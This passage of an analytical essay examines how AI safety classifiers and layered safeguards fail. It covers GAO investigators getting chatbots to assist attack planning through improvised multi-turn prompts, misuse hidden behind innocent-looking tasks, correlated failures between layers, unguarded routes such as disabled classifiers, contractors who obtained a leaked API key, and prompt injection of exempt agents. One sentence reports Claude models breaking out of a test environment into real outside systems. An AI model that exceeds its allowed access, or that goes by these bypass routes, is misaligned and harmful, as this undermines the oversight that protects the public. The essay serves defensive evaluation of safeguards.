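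Facebook gave its explanation the following week in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, where Rosen wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of examples of the content it is meant to detect. The company had plenty of examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but very few of live footage of a mass shooting. Lowering the threshold alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because if the software flagged thousands of similar-looking livestreamed video games, reviewers could miss the one real attack among them.

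User reports were supposed to catch what the software missed, but the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook prioritized reports about recently live videos only if they mentioned suicide, and this one didn't. The company had designed that rule around a known danger, so its human backup had much the same gap as its classifier. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views.

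Once Facebook knew about the video, it could look for copies, which is much easier than recognizing a new kind of harm. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them, so the matching software stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found. It missed many of the rest because the video circulated in more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people edited it deliberately to get past the software, while others had filmed a television or computer screen. Facebook responded partly by matching the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture changed.

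To fill the gap in its training data, Facebook also collected police body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations, according to Gizmodo. Its systems had needed five minutes of a broadcast to detect violence, and the company reported that they could now flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds. However, they later failed to flag two broadcasts, one showing the shooting of a retired police chief and the other showing a man shooting his girlfriend. Training on footage that resembles the last attack may not help much with a shooting filmed from a different position.

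AI developers have an advantage here because they can have a language model write examples of attacks that have never happened. But the model writes examples only for the categories in the constitution, so somebody has to think of the harm first. This is hardest for novel weapons, because nobody can list all the relevant questions in advance.

### Noticing that traffic has changed

A developer may not notice that its classifier has fallen behind. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, because the correct labels typically don't arrive in real time. Leong tested an alarm that works without labels. It compares the scores of the most recent messages with scores from a reference period, using a standard measure called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

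D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |share of recent messages scoring x or less − share of reference messages scoring x or less|

Suppose 98% of messages normally score 0.2 or less, but only 70% of the last 100 do. The difference at that score is 28 percentage points, so D is at least 0.28. The alarm goes off if D is higher than it normally gets by chance.

Leong tried this on four classifiers and five kinds of change in the traffic, in 800 runs. The alarm detected the change in 86.8% of them, and with a window of 100 messages it took about 40 messages on average. But these changes were unusually easy to spot, because the reference messages were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. As Leong notes, the test measured whether the alarm could detect an artificial change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Without recalibration, false alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied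 traffic like that of a real product.

This alarm would be little use against a rare attack, because replacing one message in a window of 100 changes D by at most 0.01. It could also miss a new kind of harm that gets a low score, as the Christchurch video did, because harmless messages get low scores too. Leong also describes a detector that compares the classifier's internal representations of messages. It can reveal a change in content even when the scores stay the same, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare attacks.

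Drift detection is more useful for changes that affect many users at once, such as new slang or a large group of customers writing in another language. In these cases, it can warn the developer that the error rates measured before launch may no longer apply.

### A plan made of ordinary answers

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested two of the chatbots, chosen at random, on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four provided information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

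In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) reports that investigators began with prewritten prompts from published research, which all four chatbots refused. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the previous answers. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a chatbot gave them nothing useful, but every test took less than 12.

GAO checked the results by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visiting suggested locations. According to Brinsa, it called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. The investigators didn't build a device and couldn't check every step. They also found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would make the targets hard to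 see.

GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but it was concerned that the chatbots could combine it into a workable plan within hours rather than weeks or months. If the danger comes from the combination, a classifier that judges each answer separately may find nothing to block.

The difference can be large, judging by OpenAI's own figures. According to Brinsa, the company told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and that three of them, about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. OpenAI's finding and GAO's can both be true.

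OpenAI counted responses, whereas GAO judged the information the investigators had collected by the end. Three bad answers may be enough if they contain the facts an attacker is missing. The other 322 answers may also have helped, since no sensible policy forbids a chatbot from saying when a public event takes place or how to drive there. The standards also differed, since OpenAI asked whether each answer complied with its policy and GAO asked whether someone could probably act on the information. Because GAO withheld the details to prevent misuse, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations matters most.

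A version of Bayes' rule shows how a series of innocent-looking messages can add up to strong evidence:

odds that the user is an attacker after n messages = odds at the start × rⁿ

Here r is the probability that an attacker would send a given message, divided by the probability that a harmless user would. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and r = 2 for each message.

| Suspicious messages so far | Approximate odds that the user is an attacker |
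|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 98 |
| 20 | 10 to 1 |

No reasonable developer would block any one of these messages by itself, but all 20 together would justify a close look. The evidence would build up more slowly than the number of messages suggests because, as with repeated flags, one person's messages aren't independent. A novelist writing about a bombing, or someone planning security for a convention center, might also send 20 such messages.

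A classifier that reads the whole conversation, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, can take such a build-up into account, but it may still fail to recognize the pattern. Google's probe reads the entire prompt and still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns.

Refusals are also useful evidence. GAO reports that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts. Yet the investigators still got what they wanted, and one company suspended their account only after testing had ended, according to Brinsa. After a serious refusal, a developer could lower the classifier's threshold for the rest of the conversation, making it harder to reword a request until it works. But honest people also reword questions that a classifier wrongly blocks, and a virologist who did so would run into even more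 blocks.

The GAO test is limited evidence about classifiers because it examined whole products. We can't tell whether classifiers or refusal training failed, or whether the companies' blocking classifiers were meant to cover homemade bombs and attacks on substations. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once and didn't disclose which one produced which result. The test therefore shows that these failures were possible with modest effort, but not how often they would happen or which company had the best safeguards.

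All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Brinsa objects that these assurances are no substitute for repeating the test. A second test would be informative, especially if the companies reviewed whole conversations as well as individual responses. GAO sensibly published no bypass techniques, but this makes its findings harder for others to check.

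### When only the purpose is harmful

Anthropic said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, but according to Mascaro, it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. This problem differs from that of a plan spread over many messages, because even a classifier that reads the whole conversation can't observe what the user will do afterwards.

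DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), published before classifiers became a main safeguard, noted that in many phases of a cyberattack, the output useful to an attacker, such as a script or the text of an email, closely resembles output for harmless tasks. GAO has likewise written that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

Better training wouldn't solve this. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a message, r in the formula is 1, and the odds don't change however many such messages arrive. A classifier can then block everyone who sends the message or let everyone through, but it can't separate the two groups.

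Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes some operations made up largely of tasks that also have innocent versions. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI to register web domains, configure servers and organize hundreds of gigabytes of data. It also spent several days working out how a drone's vision system worked and which suppliers it depended on. An engineer might do any of this as part of ordinary work, but here the data and the drone software were stolen, and the domains and servers were for sending fraudulent emails.

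Another operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code by mistake. Security researchers look for the same mistakes to report them. A third attacker, who had already broken into a software company, used Claude to understand the company's programming interfaces and build tools for exporting data in bulk. This is routine work for anyone connecting two business systems.

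Some of the activity in these cases looked suspicious. The espionage group also had AI agents modify its malicious software whenever security products detected it, which few honest users need help with. Anthropic found and disrupted all the operations in its report, so it did eventually discover the attackers' purpose. But it selected these cases as its most notable and novel, and we can't infer from them how many similar operations it missed.

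Discovery can also come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic reports that one attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly review, like the one that follows Claude's self-assessments, probably wouldn't catch such an attack in time, though it could help protect later victims.

Asking users to explain themselves is a weak solution because explanations are easy to invent. Brinsa describes the problem as a safeguard that relies on a signal the attacker writes. If a classifier becomes more permissive whenever someone claims to be testing their own system, attackers will soon make the same claim, and the claim will no longer be useful evidence.

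Facts that are harder to fake are more informative, such as proof that a company owns the system its employee wants to test. But a good record is not enough. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A check of the attacker's professional history might have found two companies that were satisfied with the attacker's work. Permission for a specific job on a specific system is better evidence than a general reputation, though it takes more work to verify.

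### What wider context costs

Giving the classifier the whole conversation, and perhaps the user's earlier conversations, can help it detect hidden purposes as well as plans scattered across requests. A request to export a customer database looks more suspicious if the same user was trying passwords on the company's login page an hour earlier.

More context takes more computation, and a simple design becomes wasteful quickly. If a separate classifier rereads the entire conversation after every exchange, then

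tokens read = tokens per exchange × n(n + 1) / 2

where n is the number of exchanges. With 500 tokens per exchange, a classifier that reads each exchange once would process 50,000 tokens in a conversation of 100 exchanges. One that starts again from the beginning every time would process about 2.5 million, or 50 times as many. Developers can avoid most of this within a single conversation by reusing the protected model's work, as probes and self-assessment do.

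That shortcut is less practical for a user's full history. Someone with 300 past conversations of 10,000 tokens each has a history of 3 million tokens, about three times the longest prompt that Gemini accepts. Keeping the model's stored work for every user over several months would take a huge amount of memory. A developer could instead save a 200-token summary of each conversation, reducing the history to 60,000 tokens. But the person or model writing each summary has to choose what to keep, and could leave out details that are important to a scattered plan because they seemed unimportant at the time.

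The loss of privacy may be harder to reduce. To connect messages sent weeks apart, a developer has to keep them and link them to a person or an account. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the developer has to keep linked records on 99,999 other people for each attacker. People discuss their illnesses, legal problems and unfinished business plans with chatbots, and a longer history is more damaging if a thief steals it or an employee misuses it. Some honest users, including people who need help, would also stop asking sensitive questions.

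A developer could limit the damage by deleting the text of conversations fairly soon and keeping only a record of serious flags. It could also open a user's wider history only after the current conversation triggers a flag, which would save computation. These compromises seem sensible for most kinds of misuse. However, both depend on at least one conversation looking suspicious by itself, so they offer little protection against someone who splits a plan into parts that all look ordinary.

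Even a complete account history may not be the history of one person. Attackers described in Anthropic's report stole a victim's keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anyone checking that account's past would have found a legitimate customer. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts or several companies' chatbots, so that no single developer has the whole conversation.

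## Why several safeguards can fail together

The usual answer to the gaps in a classifier is to add another safeguard. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and their misses have nothing to do with each other, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. A third layer of the same quality would bring it down to about one in 8,000. But this multiplication is valid only if a miss by the first layer tells us nothing about whether the second will miss too. A request disguised well enough to fool one classifier will often fool another.

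### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, because a flood can stop the spare pump along with the main one. They often correct for it with a number called the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes as the standard treatment of failures with a common cause. In its simplest form, a share β of each layer's misses comes from a cause that defeats both layers, and the remaining misses are independent:

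joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of harmful requests, and 20% of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats both layers. These shared causes let 1% of harmful requests past both layers. The remaining misses coincide by chance on another 0.16% (4% × 4%). The joint miss rate is therefore 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% expected if the layers failed independently.

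| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Harmful requests that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.48% |
| 20% | 1.16% |
| 50% | 2.56% |
| 100% | 5% |

With β at 20%, adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the joint miss rate only from 1.16% to about 1.01%, because the common cause would still make all three fail. Halving the miss rates of the original two layers would cut the joint rate to 0.54%, roughly half its original value, whereas simply multiplying the two miss rates would suggest a fall to a quarter. Lowering β from 20% to 5% would reduce the joint rate slightly more, even if neither layer became more accurate.

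The model is crude, since real requests don't divide neatly into those that get past every layer and those that get past layers at random, but it is a much better starting point than assuming β is zero.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped that if several people wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. The versions would vote on each answer, and the majority would outvote any single mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this idea.

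Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

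Programs from different universities shared mistakes, so the overlap can't have come only from classmates thinking alike. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup for those 37 failures.

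About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch careless slips, which differ from person to person, and leave behind misunderstandings that many people share. Something similar could happen when one red team tests two safeguards, because the developer fixes only the weaknesses that the team thinks of, and the others remain in both safeguards.

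The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They could measure the overlap in failures because they had a million test cases. For software that people's lives depend on, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence, because the required failure rates are too low to test. AI developers have a milder version of this problem. By the rule of three, showing that two layers together miss less than 0.25% of attacks takes about 1,200 varied attacks with no joint misses, and showing that they miss fewer than one in a million takes about three million.

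AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this approach to reliability again. Whether it works better this time depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

### Language models make similar mistakes

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

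Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of their shared errors.

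These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not joint miss rates, which measure how often both are wrong. A classifier has only two labels, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is easier to relate to safeguards. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

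similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity of two classifiers can be measured by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. This gives 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Suppose two classifiers are each right 90% of the time. By chance, they would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would agree in 82%. If they actually agree in 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are then both wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%.

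Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this also holds for safeguards, upgrading both layers to newer models could lower p and raise β at the same time. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of older models, so it gives a reason to measure the overlap in current classifiers but doesn't estimate it.

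The same researchers found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. This could affect safety tests, because developers often use a model to grade whether an attack succeeded. If the grader resembles the classifier being tested, it may overlook the same harmful answers, and the test will then undercount the classifier's misses.

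Yang's study is closer to how safeguards work in practice. It tested two Claude models as judges on 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and that a safeguard should block, such as destroying data or exposing passwords. Each judge missed 59 of them, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46%.

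Combining judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek overlapped in their misses with the Claude models, and with each other, about as much as the Claude models did among themselves. Pairing a Claude judge with a list of 174 fixed rules that searched for text patterns worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either of the two Claude judges, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%.

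Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(typical miss rate of one layer)

By this measure, two AI judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. This doesn't justify relying on fixed rules, though, because they missed 53% of the actions in a specialized area they hadn't been written for. Nobody in the study was trying to evade them, either, whereas spammers have been getting around rules of this kind for decades.

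Agreement can also give people false confidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that when groups of three models answered medical questions, many of the high-risk errors were unanimous. A doctor who treated agreement as confirmation would have accepted those errors.

### What AI safeguards have in common

The layers around an AI model can share weaknesses for several reasons:

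| What the layers share | How both can miss the same request |
|---|---|
| Base model | Both start with the same gaps, such as a language the base model reads poorly |
| Synthetic training data | The model that wrote the examples never produced one like this |
| Written rules | The rules leave out a harm, so neither layer learns to flag it |
| Supplier | One faulty update or mistaken policy affects both |
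| The protected model as judge | A prompt that misleads the model may also mislead it when it reviews its own answer |

A developer can fix some of these fairly easily, for example by having a second group of experts write the rules for the second layer without seeing the first set. Others are harder to avoid. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can still share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so buying the second layer from another company may reduce shared failures less than the developer expects.

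Two layers can have different parts and still lack the same information. For example, neither the original input classifier nor the original output classifier of Sharma and colleagues read the question and the answer together. Anthropic's newer probe, by contrast, depends on the protected model's own activations but still complements the separate classifier. A list of shared parts can help identify possible problems, but only a test can show how much the layers' failures overlap.

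The layers' failures would still overlap somewhat even if the layers shared nothing, because some harmful requests are harder to stop than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a small open-weight model behind several different safeguards. Differences in how easily the unprotected model would answer each request explained 71% of the correlation among six of the safeguards. Yang's estimates of this share for pairs of AI judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. Replacing one layer with a very different one may therefore help less than the new layer's design suggests.

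Social media companies have deliberately made their safeguards depend on a common source by sharing databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known terrorist or child abuse material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, runs one for terrorist content. Once one company has identified a video like the Christchurch broadcast, the others can block copies without recognizing the violence themselves.

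If a reviewer mistakes a video news report for propaganda and adds its hash to a shared database, every platform that automatically blocks matches will remove the report. To the journalist who posted it, several companies will seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, although only one person watched the video. Sharing is probably still worthwhile for material that people can identify with confidence, if corrections spread as quickly as the original entries. Similarly, if AI developers pooled training examples for their classifiers, the weakest classifiers would improve, but an attack that the shared examples didn't cover would be more likely to work against all of them.

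### A gate that switched off the other defences

The order of the layers can make them fail together even if they have nothing else in common. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports this problem in its first design. The design protected two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with defences that modify the user's prompt before the model reads it. To spare harmless users, two of these defences were applied only to prompts that a classifier had flagged, so any attack the classifier missed also skipped both of them.

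The gate cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model with no added defence. Those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on the design. Even perfect defences behind the gate could have acted on only the other 184. A cascade of classifiers is also limited by its first stage, but here one mistake by the gate turned off every other added defence.

The researchers removed the gate. Their final design applies two prompt defences to every request. The model then rereads its answer without the preceding conversation and replaces the answer with a refusal if it seems harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, first with a fixed set of prompts and then with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per request.

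| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Llama, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Two prompt defences behind the gate | 26.3% | 14.7% | – | – |
| One of those two, on every request | 20.3% | 7.0% | 56.7% | 31.3% |
| Final design | 9.7% | 4.0% | 45.0% | 11.7% |

Two defences behind the gate did worse together than one of them did alone when it ran on everything. The final design was clearly better, but on Qwen an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded almost half the time. The protected model is also the reviewer, so this layer is limited by how well that model recognizes harm. Bayoumi and colleagues note that the two models differed sharply.

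Adding a second prompt defence also achieved little. On Qwen, it lowered the success rate for fixed prompts from 20.3% to 18.3%, while adding the check on the answer then lowered it to 9.7%. Both prompt defences depend on the model obeying an added instruction, so an attacker who can get the model to ignore one instruction may be able to get it to ignore the other. In separate tests with ten attempts, 73% of the requests that got past one prompt defence also got past a second, but the second failed on 60% of all requests. The small gain from combining prompt defences is therefore better evidence that they share a weakness.

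These were small models with simple defences, so we can infer little from the percentages about the classifiers at large AI companies. But the mistake with the gate is easy to repeat, because developers sensibly want to save compute and avoid interfering with harmless users. Any system in which one check decides whether the others run has the same weakness.

### What the second layer still catches

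A second layer can be worth having even when its misses overlap with those of the first. In the example with β at 20%, two layers miss 1.16% of harmful requests, which is much worse than 0.25% but much better than the 5% that one layer would miss. The general relationship is

joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × (1 − share of those misses that the second layer catches)

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second layer, but it still helps as long as it blocks anything that the first lets through. In the example, the second layer catches about 77% of the first layer's misses, compared with the 95% it would catch without the common cause.

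Developers should publish this share, because a layer's own miss rate can be a poor guide to how much it adds. In Yang's test, the second AI judge caught 30 of the 59 actions that the first had missed. The rules caught 52 of them, although they had a higher miss rate on their own. Yang also tried an expanded set of rules, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by about a fifth. It caught nothing new when combined with any group of three judges, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules could have added.

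To measure the share, a developer has to run both layers on every test attack and record whether the second layer catches the ones the first missed. A good first layer misses few attacks, so the sample will be small. Yang's result of 30 out of 59 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the first layer misses only 1% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks leaves about ten cases for judging the second. Developers should therefore publish the number of cases along with the share.

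The figure should also come from attacks on the complete system, since a real attacker will look for requests that get past all the layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately and counted the requests that got past every one, which suggested that attacks on the combination would succeed 47% of the time. When they attacked all six together, 57% of attacks succeeded. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.

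A seventh safeguard, a separate classifier, was far stronger than the others. It cut the success rate from 74% to 3% by itself, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. But it let through 19% against a second method of attack, even though that method used about a thirtieth as many attempts. A catch rate measured against one kind of attack may not apply to another.

Each extra layer can also block more harmless requests. With all seven safeguards running, Alotaibi and Ahmed's model failed to answer 83% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% with no safeguards. The estimate from testing each safeguard separately was 60%. Honest users are better off when the layers' mistakes overlap, because two layers that wrongly block the same 1% of requests do no more damage than one.

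Developers should report how many additional attacks each layer stops and how many additional harmless requests it blocks. In Bayoumi and colleagues' final design, the check on the answer stopped about 47% of the fixed-prompt attacks that had got past the prompt defences on Qwen, and about a third on Llama. It caused only 16 of the design's 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. The prompt defences caused the rest, so a developer who wants fewer wrongful refusals should try weakening those first.

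## Traffic that never reaches the classifier

A classifier can't stop a request that it never receives, and a second layer doesn't help if the request skips that one too. If harmful requests arrive at random, the share that the system stops is

protection = share of traffic covered × detection rate

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, and 90% of all traffic passes through it. The system then stops 85.5% of harmful requests. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this to 89.1%, and even a perfect classifier would stop only 90%. Sending all traffic through the original classifier would stop 95%.

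People who want help with a weapon don't arrive at random, because they can look for a way in that has no classifier. For someone who can choose among several routes,

protection = detection rate on the weakest route

If 99% of a company's traffic goes through products with the same classifier and 1% goes through an internal tool without one, the first formula gives about 94%, but an attacker who can use the tool faces no classifier.

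Some routes are harder to enter than others, so an attacker would compare the total effort each route takes, including defeating any safeguards on it. In Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33. If an attacker could reach an unprotected route with 20 hours of effort, strengthening the classifier until a jailbreak took 500 hours wouldn't make the attack any harder. thezvi suspects there's a good chance that someone claiming to have got around Anthropic's classifiers would have avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

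### Eleven months without biology classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web reports that the roughly 133 million exchanges the classifiers did not screen came from about 50,000 people. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

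The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of what the classifiers would have caught and sent nothing to reviewers. Even if users had asked thousands of questions about growing viruses, Anthropic's staff would have seen no sign of them.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the least sophisticated attackers it worries about, individuals or small groups with limited resources. It says such a person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer. Getting hired may therefore have been the least protected route to an unguarded model during those 11 months.

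Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period to find out whether anyone had taken advantage. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Employees checked those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. None showed clear misuse, though a few might have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

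This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about red-teamers. An attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would be among the 378, asking forbidden questions like everyone else in that group. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378 and all were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. Reading all 378 might not rule out misuse either, because a transcript doesn't show what the person did with the answers. The search also relied on one model, Sonnet 5, so these figures leave out any harmful exchange it failed to recognize.

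Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning depends on the disputed assumption that an attacker needs months of help, as does Anthropic's main safety argument.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was open, and now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report discussed at length how hard the classifiers were to defeat but missed a route on which they weren't running. The oversight is one reason Anthropic later raised its February rating to "low". The company says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's record is worse than its rivals' or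 it has only disclosed more.

### Contractors with an access key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without biology classifiers. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic had withheld this model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

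Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took the model's files or reached customer data. thezvi doubts that anyone used the access for biological weapons and would worry more about distillation (training another model on a stronger model's answers).

The response took only 90 minutes, but the access path had already been open for several weeks. Assuming three weeks, the response time was about 0.3% of the total exposure. Halving it would have made almost no difference, whereas discovering the problem a week earlier would have cut the exposure by a third.

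### Deliberate exemptions

Some people use Claude without the blocking classifiers because Anthropic has agreed to it. Anthropic listed these exemptions in February 2026:

| Who is exempt | Number of people | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic's manual vetting |
| Users of Claude Gov on the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks | No fixed limit | US security clearance and access to the network |
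| Other users | A few hundred | Anthropic's manual vetting |

Millions of people hold the clearances needed to use the government product, but they can use it only on isolated networks, from locations that meet the government's security standards. Outside government, Anthropic had agreed to exempt at most about 10,000 people and a few hundred more. The faulty flag exempted nearly five times that number.

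Vetting is supposed to make up for the missing classifier. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of what they wanted to do (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025 it was checking whether an organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. In November 2025 it added a check on whether an applicant's activities could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

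That month Anthropic also stopped exempting large organizations as a whole. It still reviews security at the level of the organization, but only employees who can show that they need an exemption now get one. The number of exempt accounts matters because an attacker needs only one of them:

chance that at least one account is compromised = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of accounts and p is the yearly chance that someone steals or misuses a given one. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one account is compromised in a year is about 3% for 300 accounts and 63% for 10,000. These figures assume that accounts are compromised independently, but accounts at one company share security systems, so a single break-in could expose many of them at once.

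Most account thieves would have no interest in biology, and many wouldn't know their stolen account was exempt. Anthropic also monitors exempt customers' usage and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. It judged misuse of an exemption to be unlikely "though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

An attacker might also hijack an exempt customer's AI agent without stealing anything, by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with a biological weapon. One of its arguments is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already use them to get free computing for ordinary work, and nobody is known to have done this on a significant scale.

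This is reasonable evidence that mass hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence that a targeted attack is. Someone with a few crucial questions might need one agent for an afternoon, rather than the thousands that a business selling stolen computing would need every day. They would still have to find an exempt agent, which is probably the better reason not to worry much about this route.

Anthropic also exempts its own model tests from these safeguards. In the security tests where Claude models got into real outside systems, Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse. Testers have good reason to do this, since they want to know what the model can do rather than what the classifier will block. But the test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards, and in these cases it failed to do so.

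### What happened at Facebook

Facebook had a much larger system of exemptions, called cross-check. It gave posts by users such as politicians and celebrities an extra review, to avoid the embarrassment of wrongly removing them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 that the program had grown to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were immune from enforcement altogether. Others had posts that broke the rules but stayed up pending a review that often never happened. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported that decisions on these users' posts took more than five days on average.

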